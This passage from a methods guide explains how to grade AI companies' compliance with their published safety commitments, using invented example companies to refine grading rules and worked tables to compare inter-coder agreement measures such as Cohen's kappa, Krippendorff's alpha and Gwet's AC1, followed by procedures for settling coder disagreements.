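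Passages can also conflict. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG) that can challenge management, but the company says its leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for having people who can challenge decisions about risk. A specific passage should generally override a general one. If both are equally specific, the coder should grade the weaker one, because the company could rely on it later. The coder should record both passages. When a coder grades conduct, evidence that a company acted against a promise should rule out "met", even if the company also took steps in the right direction. Wang and colleagues credited Meta for protecting children despite its encryption because they wanted a consistent baseline, but that is too generous for a claim of compliance.

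Some promises depend on what competitors do. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep it from applying. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, but it then had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to cite small increases in risk relative to competitors when justifying a release. Stelling and colleagues report the industry's argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards.

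That may be a good reason to write such a clause, but the coder still has to grade the promise that remains. The simplest test is to imagine that every competitor does the minimum and see what the company would still have to do. If it would have to do nothing, it has made no firm promise. If it would still have to publish its reasons or notify a government, the coder can grade that duty. When grading conduct, the coder also needs to check whether the company used the clause. A company that kept its safeguards when the clause allowed it to lower them has met its promise in full.

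### A complete entry

The following invented entry is about what a company did, as far as published evidence shows.

| Part | First draft |
|---|---|
| Question | Did an outside organisation test the model for dangerous abilities before release? |
| Admissible evidence | The model card and any report by the tester, up to the cut-off date. The framework does not count, because it contains only plans. |
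| Met | The evidence names the tester, shows that testing took place before release and describes the results. |
| Partly met | The evidence shows testing before release but lacks the tester's name, the results or both. |
| Not met | The evidence shows that no outside testing took place before release. |
| No evidence found | The folder contains nothing on outside testing for dangerous abilities. |
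| Example of "met" | "Harrow Lab tested the model for cyberattack skills in March. The model completed 4 of 20 tasks. We released it on 2 April." |
| Near miss | "We gave 200 customers early access and fixed the faults they reported." Customers who report faults are not testing for dangerous abilities, so the grade is "no evidence found". |

This looks clear enough until two coders apply it to passages from the model cards of three invented companies.

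| Company | Passage | One coder | The other coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarvin | "Before release, the Dunmere Institute tested an earlier version of the model and found no meaningful help with biological weapons." | Met | Partly met |
| Ostrel | "Two outside organisations tested the model for cyberattack skills before launch. We have agreed not to name them or publish their findings." | Partly met | Partly met |
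| Pellam | "Larch Security began testing the model for cyberattack skills a week before our May launch. It finished in June, and its full report is on our website." | Met | Not met |

The coders agree about Ostrel, which plainly lacks a name and results. On Tarvin, one coder accepts the institute's conclusion as a description of results, while the other wants to know what the test was and how the model did. Neither has considered whether an earlier version counts as "the model", and a third coder might decide that it doesn't and give Tarvin no credit. The coders are two grades apart on Pellam. One notes that testing took place before release, and the other notes that nobody had completed a test by then.

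We can settle the Pellam case by looking at the purpose of the promise. Companies test before release so that they know the findings when they decide whether to go ahead, and Pellam launched without the findings. The revised rule therefore requires testing to be finished before release and counts how many of the other elements were met.

| Part | Revised rule |
|---|---|
| Compulsory element | A body that the company neither owns nor controls finished testing for a severe risk before release day. Paid testers count. "Tested before launch" is enough unless the evidence shows that testing continued. |
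| Detail: tester | The evidence names the body. |
| Detail: version | The body tested the released version, or the company explains how the tested version differed. Coders read "the model" as the released version unless the evidence shows otherwise. |
| Detail: results | The evidence names a test and gives its outcome. |
| Met | The compulsory element and all three details |
| Partly met | The compulsory element and fewer than three details; the coder records which |
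| Not met | The evidence shows that no outside testing finished before release. |
| No evidence found | The evidence does not show whether any outside testing finished before release. |

Tarvin now gets "partly met" with one detail, the tester's name. Ostrel also gets "partly met" with one detail, the version. Pellam gets "not met". The assessor should publish the details along with the grades, because Tarvin and Ostrel share a grade for different reasons.

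Pellam's grade is right for a question about testing before release, though some readers will find it unfair. Pellam published a full report by a named tester and got the lowest grade of the three, while Ostrel got a higher grade for a statement that nobody outside the company can check. A second indicator, on publishing outside findings, would credit Pellam for its report. The author should try the revised rule on new passages before using it, since it is easy to make a rule fit the three cases that prompted it.

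### What precision costs

Narrow rules leave coders less to disagree about but can miss a commitment's purpose. Two indicators that Wan and colleagues tightened in the 2025 Transparency Index show both effects.

Earlier editions gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues thought this rewarded useless disclosures, such as saying that a language model can generate text. The new version requires "a list of capabilities that were *specifically optimized* for during post-training", the stage after initial training in which developers refine a model's skills and behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies provide one. Others list what their models do well without making clear whether they set out to build those abilities.

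Coders now have something definite to look for, but the indicator no longer measures the same thing. A company can earn the point with a list that omits a dangerous ability the model acquired without anyone trying to give it one. This may not matter much in an index of transparency about how companies build their models, but anyone who used the indicator to learn what a model can do would miss some of the abilities that matter most for safety.

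The other indicator covers whether outsiders can reproduce a company's tests of its model's capabilities. Earlier editions had no clear standard for this, and the new rule requires the company to release its code and prompts. Twelve of the 13 companies publish results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM release the code and prompts. Scorers now check for particular materials instead of judging whether a description is good enough. However, a company without those materials fails even if its written description would let a competent researcher rebuild the test, and a company whose code does not run could pass if the scorer only checks that the files exist. Scorers agreed more often in this edition than in earlier ones, but many other indicators also changed, so the tighter wording may not be the reason.

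Companies can also read codebooks and use a precise rule to find the easiest way to earn a grade. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for defining danger thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Under the tighter test for trust and safety teams, it could publish the size of its team while ignoring the team's advice.

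A safeguard against this is to state the purpose of each indicator in a sentence at the top of its entry. Coders grade by the rule but flag any grade that seems to defeat the purpose. They should not change the grade themselves, since each coder would do so in different cases. The author reviews the flags and either revises the rule for every company or publishes the flag beside the grade. This works better than loosening the rules, because coders would then disagree about which companies were meeting the purpose.

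Some qualities can't be graded by counting elements. One is whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low, which is the first thing Alaga and colleagues ask graders to judge. Their letter grades suit such questions if experts assign them and record their reasons. The assessor should publish these letter grades as expert opinion, separately from the grades for whether a company kept its promises.

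## Collecting independent grades and measuring agreement

Once the evidence is closed and the rules are written, two or more people can grade the same pairs and compare their results. The comparison is informative only if they worked alone from the same instructions. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) adds that the pairs in the test should be a random sample of the pairs in the study, and that the graders should be the kind of people another team could find. Two people who wrote the codebook together don't qualify, because they know what they meant by each rule, so at least one grader should come from outside the drafting team.

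### Training and the pilot

Coders should train on material from outside the study, such as invented passages or the framework of a company the assessor isn't grading. Each coder grades perhaps 20 examples alone, then compares their grades with those of the codebook's author. If coders trained on pairs from the study, they would remember the answers, and their later agreement would partly reflect memory.

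The pilot then tests the codebook rather than the coders. In the standard procedure that *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes, researchers write guidelines, test whether coders agree, use the disagreements to revise the guidelines, and repeat until agreement is good enough to start the full study. During the pilot, coders grade alone first and then discuss their grades. The codebook's author learns from these discussions that, for example, one coder reads "the model" as the released version and another as any version.

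Pilot grades should not count towards the final agreement figure. The coders have discussed the pilot pairs and the author has rewritten the rules to fit them, so grading those pairs again would show higher agreement than grading new ones. The first-round grades would understate agreement, because the coders used the codebook before it was revised.

Repeated testing also gives coders more chances to pass by luck, even when every test uses new pairs. Suppose the assessor requires 80% raw agreement on a test of 50 pairs, and the coders' true agreement rate is 75%. They have a 26% chance of passing any one test and a 60% chance of passing at least one of three. The assessor should therefore freeze the codebook, test once on pairs that nobody has discussed, and publish the result. If agreement is too low and the codebook needs another revision, the assessor should publish both the old figure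 and the new one.

### Working alone

Each coder should fill in a separate grading sheet without seeing anyone else's. A coder who finds a rule unclear should write to the codebook's author, who replies to all the coders at once and adds the answer to the codebook. Coders should not settle the question among themselves, since that would create an unwritten convention.

It usually works better to grade all companies on one indicator before moving to the next. The coder then applies one rule at a time, and a good impression of a company on one question is less likely to influence its grade on the next. Each coder should take the companies in a different random order. Otherwise, if everyone becomes stricter or more tired towards the end, the same companies will be disadvantaged each time.

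Hiding company names can also limit the effect of reputation, but only for some indicators. It is feasible when coders are judging the wording of a short passage, such as whether a promise to hire auditors is firm. Someone who will not be grading replaces the names of the company, its models and its committees with neutral labels. This is rarely feasible for a whole framework, because anyone who follows the field will recognise the structure and vocabulary. It can also remove evidence about conduct, since a grade may depend on which model the company released on which day. Asking coders to guess each company helps check whether the labels worked. With 12 companies, random guesses would be right about one time in 12, so a coder who names half of them correctly has recognised companies despite the labels.

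### How many pairs to grade twice

In a study of a few hundred pairs, two coders should grade every pair so that the assessor can find and resolve all disagreements before publishing. If that costs too much, the assessor can get second grades for a random sample drawn from all companies and indicators. Coders shouldn't know which pairs are in the sample, since they might grade those more carefully.

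Larger samples measure agreement more precisely. If true raw agreement is 80%, a sample of 50 pairs gives a result within about 11 percentage points of it 95% of the time. With 100 pairs the margin is 8 points, and with 200 it is between 5 and 6. These margins assume that disagreements on different pairs are unrelated, so they are probably too narrow when many pairs come from one company's document.

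Measuring agreement on rare grades takes far more pairs. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from a text-analysis program's manual, gives the rule of thumb that a sample should produce at least five chance agreements on each code, which here means each grade. If each of two graders gives a grade to a share *p* of *N* pairs, they will agree on it by chance about *Np*² times, so *N* must be at least 5/*p*². That is 45 pairs for a grade used a third of the time and 500 for one used a tenth of the time.

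A sample large enough to measure overall agreement may still be too small to show which grading rule is faulty. For example, a fifth of the 780 pairs that Stelling and colleagues graded would be 156, or two or three per criterion.

### Five measures on one table

Suppose coders A and B have each graded the same 100 pairs.

| | B: met | B: partly met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 20 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
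| A: partly met | 8 | 22 | 6 | 36 |
| A: not met | 2 | 8 | 28 | 38 |
| Total | 30 | 36 | 34 | 100 |

**Raw agreement** is the share of pairs on the diagonal: *A*ₒ = (20 + 22 + 28)/100 = 0.70.

Some of these matches would occur even if both coders ignored the evidence. **Cohen's kappa** compares raw agreement with the agreement to expect if each coder kept the same totals but handed out the grades at random. Coder A gave "met" to 26% of pairs and coder B to 30%, so they would both give it to 0.26 × 0.30 of the pairs by chance. Adding the same product for the other two grades gives the expected agreement:

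*A*ₑ = 0.26 × 0.30 + 0.36 × 0.36 + 0.38 × 0.34 = 0.337

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ)/(1 − *A*ₑ) = (0.70 − 0.337)/(1 − 0.337) = 0.55

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance. Here they achieved 55% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

**Weighted kappa** takes account of how far apart the grades are. The assessor sets a penalty *w* for each combination of grades, with 0 for a match. If *o* is the share of pairs in a cell of the table and *e* is the share to expect by chance, then:

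κ_w = 1 − Σ*wo*/Σ*we*

Linear weights give a penalty of 0.5 to a split between neighbouring grades and 1 to a split between "met" and "not met". The table has 28 neighbouring splits and 2 wide ones, so the average observed penalty is (28 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/100 = 0.16. The expected penalty is 0.433, which makes weighted kappa 0.63. Quadratic weights square the penalties, so the penalty for a neighbouring split drops to 0.25. The average observed penalty then falls to 0.09 and the expected penalty to 0.318, which raises weighted kappa to 0.72.

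**Krippendorff's alpha** uses disagreement instead of agreement: α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. To calculate *D*ₑ, it pools all coders' grades. Together, A and B gave 56 grades of "met", 72 of "partly met" and 72 of "not met". Two of these 200 grades drawn at random would differ with probability 0.666, which is *D*ₑ. The coders disagreed on 30% of pairs, so *D*ₒ is 0.30 and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.666 = 0.55.

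That is nominal alpha, which counts every disagreement equally. Ordinal alpha also takes the order of the grades into account. It defines the distance between two grades as half the number of times coders gave each one, plus the number of times they gave any grade in between. Coders gave "met" 56 times and "partly met" 72 times, so the distance between those grades is 28 + 36 = 64. The distance from "partly met" to "not met" is 72, and from "met" to "not met" it is 136. Weighting each disagreement by the square of its distance gives an ordinal alpha of 0.72.

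**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. With *q* grades, and π_k as the average share of pairs to which the coders gave grade *k*:

*A*ₑ = Σπ_k(1 − π_k)/(*q* − 1)

In this table *A*ₑ is 0.331, and AC1 is 0.55.

| Measure | Value here | More than two coders | Missing grades | Ordered grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | Average over all pairs of coders | Only where two grades exist | No |
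| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | Not in its original form | No | No |
| Weighted kappa | 0.63 or 0.72 | Not in its original form | No | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 nominal, 0.72 ordinal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.55 | Yes | Not in its original form | Only in a weighted version, AC2 |

Alpha is the best default for a compliance study, mainly because it can be calculated when some grades are missing, as they are in real teams. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) describes the method, which compares every grade a pair received with every other grade for that pair. Each comparison has a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of grades the pair received, so a pair with four grades counts twice as much as a pair with two. A pair with only one grade is left out because there is nothing to compare that grade with.

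In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) used simulations with five or ten coders to test how missing grades affect measures of agreement. When they deleted half of the grades at random, the average error in alpha stayed below 1%. Fleiss' K, a common measure for several coders, came out 24% to 26% too low because it can only use units that every coder has graded.

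However, the simulations deleted grades at random, whereas coders skip the hard pairs. If two coders leave out the ambiguous passages, alpha will be high because the remaining pairs are easy. Coders should therefore grade every assigned pair and record any doubts in the confidence column.

The codes "no evidence found" and "not applicable" need separate treatment because neither has a place on the scale from "met" to "not met". An assessor can first use nominal alpha to measure agreement on whether a pair can be graded, and then calculate ordinal alpha for the pairs that both coders graded. Artstein accepts this kind of split when the coders make two separate decisions. The split can also reveal low agreement on the first decision. In one of his examples, three people matched questions to a fixed list of meanings with an alpha of 0.49, but alpha was only 0.38 for the simpler decision of whether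 a question fitted the list at all.

### Why one table gives such different figures

The figures in the first table range from 0.55 to 0.72, although all are calculated from the same grades. Raw agreement counts every match, including those expected by chance, while kappa, nominal alpha and AC1 correct for chance. The corrections are similar here because the coders used the three grades about equally often.

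The weighted measures are higher because 28 of the 30 splits were between neighbouring grades. Moving from kappa to quadratic weights reduces the observed disagreement by 70%, from 0.30 to 0.09, but reduces the disagreement expected by chance by only 52%, because random grading would have produced many more splits between "met" and "not met" than these coders did.

The effect can be larger in real data. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people read newspaper articles about an election and rate whether each portrayed the challenger as a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 when the ratings were treated as nominal but 0.76 when they were treated as ordinal, because most disagreements were one step apart.

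As with the number of grades, the choice should depend on what the assessor will publish. Ordinal alpha suits average scores, but it overstates agreement on separate verdicts, where the difference between "partly met" and "not met" may be all that matters.

Kappa and alpha also estimate chance agreement differently. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains that kappa estimates it for the particular people who did the grading, while alpha estimates it for arbitrary coders. An assessor usually wants to know whether other people would reach the same grades, which favours alpha. Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa for this purpose because consistent disagreement between two coders can increase it. The increase can be tiny. If coder A had given the lower grade in all 30 splits instead of 18, kappa would have risen from 0.548 to 0.556, and alpha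 would have stayed at 0.549.

### When one grade is rare

High raw agreement means little when nearly all pairs deserve the same grade. In an example from Artstein, people search a collection of texts for gene-renaming passages, which make up about 200 of its 19,000 words. Two people who each marked 200 words, with no overlap, would still agree on 98% of the collection.

Compliance studies can have the same problem. Suppose an indicator group covers something few companies do, and two coders grade 100 pairs as follows.

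| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: met | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| A: not met | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 0.90. For kappa, expected chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.870, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.870)/(1 − 0.870) = 0.23. For AC1, expected chance agreement is 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.130, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.130)/(1 − 0.130) = 0.89. Depending on which statistic they chose, an assessor could report from the same 100 pairs that the coders barely beat chance or that they agreed almost perfectly.

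Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa is the misleading figure. In one of his examples, two raters both gave a positive rating to 118 of 125 people and disagreed on the other seven. They agreed 94% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa, was slightly below zero. Gwet thinks this happens because the correction for chance treats every rating as a possible guess. In his model, raters know the answer for most cases and guess only on the rest, so only the guesses can produce chance agreement.

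Nobody can observe which grades were guesses, so Gwet estimates how common guessing was from how evenly the raters used the two grades, taking an even mixture as a sign of guessing. With "met" on 7% of pairs, the estimated share of pairs involving a guess is 4 × 0.07 × 0.93, or 26%. Gwet assumes that half of those pairs end in agreement, which gives the 0.130 in the calculation above.

A hypothetical case shows the appeal of his argument. Two coders each grade 95% of pairs correctly, whether the right answer is "met" or "not met", and they make their mistakes independently. Kappa is 0.81 if companies have met half of the commitments but only 0.45 if they have met one in 20, although the coders are just as accurate. AC1 rises from 0.81 in the first case to 0.89 in the second.

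Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that AC1 adjusts for chance in the wrong direction. When one grade dominates, chance agreement becomes more likely, so a given level of raw agreement should count for less, but AC1 makes it count for more. They show that Gwet's allowance for chance, 2π(1 − π), is the rate at which two unrelated coders with the same totals would *disagree*. This is why the allowances for kappa and AC1 in the table above add up to exactly 1.

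AC1 can therefore be high even when the coders cannot identify the rare grade at all. If A and B had each given "met" to seven pairs at random, their expected raw agreement would be 87% and AC1 would be 0.85. Vach and Gerke give a more extreme example, in which two raters each rate 90% of cases positive and disagree on 20% of cases, the most those totals allow. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

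Gwet's estimate of guessing is also hard to accept for compliance grades. If companies have met half of their commitments and the coders know every answer, the formula would still count a guess on every pair, because the grades are evenly split.

Vach and Gerke's argument is stronger for most compliance studies. In the earlier example, coders are right 95% of the time and companies have met one commitment in 20. Out of 1,000 pairs, 50 should be graded "met", and a coder will correctly identify about 48 of them. The same coder will also wrongly grade about 48 of the other 950 as "met", so half of the "met" grades are wrong. Kappa falls because of these errors, but AC1 stays high, so a reader who wants to know which companies kept their promises would not see the problem from AC1.

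Kappa can also mislead, because readers may take 0.23 to mean that the coders disagreed most of the time. The safest course is to publish the table and report agreement separately for each grade. Agreement on a grade is twice the number of pairs to which both coders gave it, divided by the total number of times they gave it. It is 176/186, or 95%, for "not met" and 4/14, or 29%, for "met". Readers can then see that the "not met" grades are fairly reliable and that nobody should rely on a "met" grade from one coder.

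### What counts as good enough

Most researchers compare their coefficient with a customary scale. Landis and Koch published the best known one in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guideline. Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. By custom, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Artstein reports that computational linguists largely settled on 0.80 because an influential paper, following Krippendorff, had recommended it. This convention is not based on how serious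 a wrong grade would be in a particular study.

The labels also depend on the coefficient. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement in the first table is "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by either weighted kappa. In the rare-grade table, it is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, applies the scale to diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Vach and Gerke object that the scale was meant only for kappa. They describe switching to AC1 while keeping the labels as an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

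An assessor should therefore choose the coefficient and the minimum before seeing any grades, and base the minimum on how the grades will be used. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics text, likewise says that how much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the assessment. Standards already differ between fields. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth lines in milk teeth, notes that agreement a psychologist would call good might be unacceptable in forensic work.

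How closely coders need to agree depends on how the grades will be used. If "met" earns 100 points, "partly met" 50 and "not met" 0, coder A's grades in the first table average 44 and coder B's average 48. An assessor who wants to report only that the industry scores in the forties could accept these grades, even though the coders disagree on 30% of pairs.

Ranking companies requires more agreement between coders. If every company has 30 indicators and disagreements occur independently at the rates in the table, replacing one coder with the other would typically change the gap between two companies by about 8 points. A company that leads by 5 points might easily have come second with the other coder.

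Before publicly accusing a company of breaking the law, an assessor should make sure that at least two coders agree on the particular grade behind the accusation, however high the overall coefficient. Coder A gave 38 grades of "not met", and coder B agreed with 28 of them, so about one in four accusations based on coder A's grades alone would have failed a check by a second coder. Even with a kappa of 0.80, the coders would disagree on about 13 of every 100 pairs, given these totals.

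### How uncertain the figure is

A coefficient from 100 pairs is an imprecise estimate. Even if all the pairs in the first table were independent of one another, the 95% confidence interval for kappa would run from about 0.41 to 0.68, which covers most of the "moderate" range and part of the "substantial" range.

Pairs are usually related, though. One hedged paragraph in a company's framework can make graders disagree on five indicators, and one loose rule can make them disagree about ten companies. Treating these disagreements as independent makes the interval too narrow.

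The usual remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. Because pairs from the same company are related, the assessor draws whole companies, keeping all of each company's grades from all coders. In a study of ten companies, each round draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The assessor then recalculates the coefficient, including its allowance for chance. After several thousand rounds, the assessor takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

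Suppose each of ten companies has ten indicators, and the coders agree on 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 1 of them, for a raw agreement of 0.70. Resampling individual company-indicator pairs gives an interval of about 0.61 to 0.79. Resampling whole companies widens it to about 0.51 to 0.87, because the result depends heavily on whether the sample includes the two companies with the lowest agreement.

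The assessor can also draw whole indicators in the same way, which shows how agreement might change with other questions rather than other companies. If the study already includes every company that the law covers, the choice of companies adds no uncertainty, so drawing indicators is the better choice. If the figure is supposed to cover both other companies and other questions, calculating both intervals and publishing the wider one is a reasonable precaution.

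The intervals that software calculates for alpha by default need checking. Hayes and Krippendorff's program resamples separate pairs of judgments rather than whole units. For their election example, it gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 and only a 1.25% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70. That chance is probably too low. When Zapf and colleagues tested Krippendorff's procedure on simulated samples of 100 units, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 60% of the time. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which describes a rival program, reports 74%. Zapf and colleagues got close to 95% by resampling whole units with all their grades.

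*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) finds that the usual estimate of alpha is somewhat too low, increasingly so with more coders, and that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow in small samples. It recommends an interval based on the jackknife, which recalculates alpha with one unit left out at a time. Leaving out one company at a time also shows how much each company affects agreement. In the example above, removing the company with one agreement out of ten raises raw agreement from 0.70 to 0.77, so the assessor should look at that company's documents first.

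None of these intervals accounts for the choice of coders. Gwet's *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) points out that coders are also a sample, and that the usual formulas do not reflect this. Two coders are too few to show how much a third would differ. An assessor also cannot draw coders with replacement because, as Artstein notes, this would sometimes compare a coder with themselves.

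### Finding the cause of low agreement

The first step is to count the splits on each indicator. If coders split on 30% of pairs overall, an indicator with ten companies should have about three splits. Five splits is not unusual, since one or two indicators in every ten would have five or more by chance. Eight is a strong sign of a bad rule, because chance would produce an indicator with eight or more splits in fewer than 2% of studies with ten indicators.

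The same check is worthwhile when overall agreement is high, because a pooled figure can hide a part of the study where coders are nearly guessing. Artstein describes four people who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.79 both overall and for direct answers, but only 0.10 for evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. The pooled figure stayed high because the raters could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct ones.

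In a compliance study, coders could easily agree that companies with long frameworks do better than companies that publish almost nothing, but disagree about which of the long frameworks is best. Alpha pooled across all companies would then be high, even though the ranking at the top would depend on the coder. The assessor should calculate agreement separately for the companies readers are most likely to compare.

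If one coder is more severe than the other, that coder tends to give the lower grade when they disagree. In the first table, coder A gave the lower grade in 18 of the 30 disagreements and coder B in 12. Two equally severe coders would produce a split at least this uneven about 36% of the time, so it is no evidence of a difference in severity. If A had given the lower grade in 27 of the 30, the assessor would need to ask how each coder treats silence and doubt, then add a rule for handling them to the codebook.

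With more than two coders, the assessor can calculate alpha for each pair. In Artstein's example, five coders had an overall alpha of 0.71. Alpha for individual pairs ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, and most of the low figures involved the same coder. Without that coder, overall alpha was 0.74. Artstein warns that this does not make the outlier a worse coder than the others, and recommends investigating the difference.

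Professional background can explain such differences. Artstein cites a study in which people read phrases from medical records, such as "possible early pneumonia", and judged how likely the condition was. Readers with medical training judged the conditions more likely than other readers did. Since doctors had written the records for other doctors, the trained readers probably came closer to the writers' meaning. Lawyers and engineers might differ in the same way over "where appropriate" in a safety framework, so the assessor should record each coder's background.

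In the table, 28 of the 30 splits involve "partly met". Agreement specific to that grade is 61%, compared with 71% for "met" and 78% for "not met". When the grades are reduced to a yes-or-no question, kappa is 0.60 for whether a company fully met the commitment and 0.65 for whether it met the commitment at least partly. The boundaries on either side of "partly met" are about equally weak, which suggests that the whole definition of that grade needs work.

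If an assessor wants to merge "partly met" with a neighbouring grade, Artstein advises rewriting the guidelines and testing them again instead of publishing the higher agreement figure from the merged grades. The options available to coders influence their choices, so coders who could choose only "met" or "not met" might not divide the old "partly met" cases where the assessor would.

The two pairs that A graded "not met" and B graded "met" are worth checking first, since this takes only minutes. A disagreement that wide often comes from a careless error. If both coders read the same passage and stand by their grades, the rule probably allows two incompatible readings, as the first draft of the outside-testing rule did for Pellam.

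When coders regrade pairs under a revised rule, the original grades should be kept unchanged. They are the only record of how much the coders agreed before anyone discussed the results, so grades that coders changed after a discussion cannot replace them in calculating agreement.

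## Settling disagreements and fixing the final grade

Readers expect one grade for each company on each indicator, so when coders disagree, the assessor needs a procedure, called adjudication, for choosing the final grade. Adjudication starts only after the assessor has measured agreement from the coders' original grades.

The assessor also needs the coders' first grades to see who gave way. Suppose a senior and a junior coder disagreed on 30 pairs, and the senior coder's grade became final on 24 of them. If each were equally likely to prevail, the senior coder would prevail at least that often in fewer than one study in 1,000. The senior coder may usually have been right, or the junior coder may have deferred. The assessor can find out by giving some of these pairs to a third coder who knows nothing about the dispute.

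### Six procedures compared

| Procedure | Steps | Errors it removes | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion to consensus | The two coders compare passages and reasons until they agree. | Slips, missed passages | Deference to the senior or more stubborn coder |
| Third coder | Another coder grades the disputed pairs without seeing the first grades. The grade with two votes stands. | One coder's slip or odd reading | A third standard of severity |
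| Majority vote | Three or more coders grade every pair, and the commonest grade stands. | Occasional individual mistakes | The one coder who found the decisive passage loses the vote |
| Senior adjudicator | One expert reads both grades and the evidence, then decides. | Misread technical terms, inconsistent rulings | The expert's own bias, anchoring on the grades shown |
| Averaging a panel | Several experts grade alone, and the assessor averages their grades. | Some of the differences in severity | A middle grade that nobody gave |
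| Delphi rounds | Experts grade, read one another's anonymous reasons and grade again. | Overlooked arguments | Drift towards the group, experts dropping out |

A third coder who grades only the disputed pairs produces the same final grades as a majority vote of three coders who grade everything, because the third can't outvote two who agree. Suppose each coder answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and they make mistakes independently. The first two are both right on 64% of pairs and disagree on 32%. The third settles 80% of those disputes correctly, so 89.6% of final grades are right. The first two are both wrong on the remaining 4%, which the third coder never sees. The gain over a single coder's 80% is smaller if coders tend to make the same mistakes.

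When there are three possible grades, three coders can each choose a different one. In one stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, three people labelled each of 3,600 items, and a senior researcher decided the 152 that had no majority. Assessors can also give more weight to coders who make fewer mistakes, but *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that a plain majority vote is often hard to beat.

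Averaging works better for overall scores than for individual verdicts. If one expert writes "met" and another writes "not met", the average is "partly met", although neither expert thinks the company partly met its commitment. Alaga and colleagues suggest publishing the variance and the experts' reasons along with the average.

Alaga and colleagues also describe a Delphi study for grading safety frameworks. Experts first grade alone and give reasons. They then receive the group's grades with anonymous summaries of the reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. Alaga and colleagues warn that this takes time and that participants may follow "leading" experts instead of the best arguments. This is most likely in the workshop, where everyone can see who is speaking. A purely written exchange would keep the reasons anonymous, but experts could no longer question one another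 directly. The rounds can stop before everyone agrees, which leaves a record of where the experts still differ.

### What the experiments found

Discussion makes the members of a group agree more with each other, but not necessarily with other groups. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes earlier studies in which two groups of reviewers discussed the same submission separately. Agreement rose within each group, but agreement between the groups did not rise and often fell. The paper's own trial tested for anchoring and found no evidence that whoever opened a discussion swayed the outcome. However, the reviewers in the trial had already written independent reviews, like coders who grade alone first.

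Research on grant applications has broadly similar findings. Some studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* estimate that discussion changes the funding outcome for only 10–13% of proposals. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that independent reviewers' grades in a European funding scheme agreed closely with each other and with the later consensus, so reviewers had few disagreements to settle in discussion.

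The closest medical parallel to compliance grading is the Risk of Bias tool from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. Reviewers read the report of a clinical trial and grade the risk of several kinds of bias as low, high or unclear. In *Testing the Risk of Bias tool showed low reliability between individual reviewers*, pairs of reviewers at four centres graded the same 30 trials and discussed them to consensus. The pairs' consensus grades agreed with each other less than individual reviewers' grades did. The individual reviewers graded a larger set of 154 trials, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that discussion made the grades more repeatable.

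The pairs disagreed more often over interpretation than over what they had found. In one example, all four pairs found the same description of who knew which treatment patients were receiving. Two pairs graded the risk low, one graded it unclear and one graded it high.

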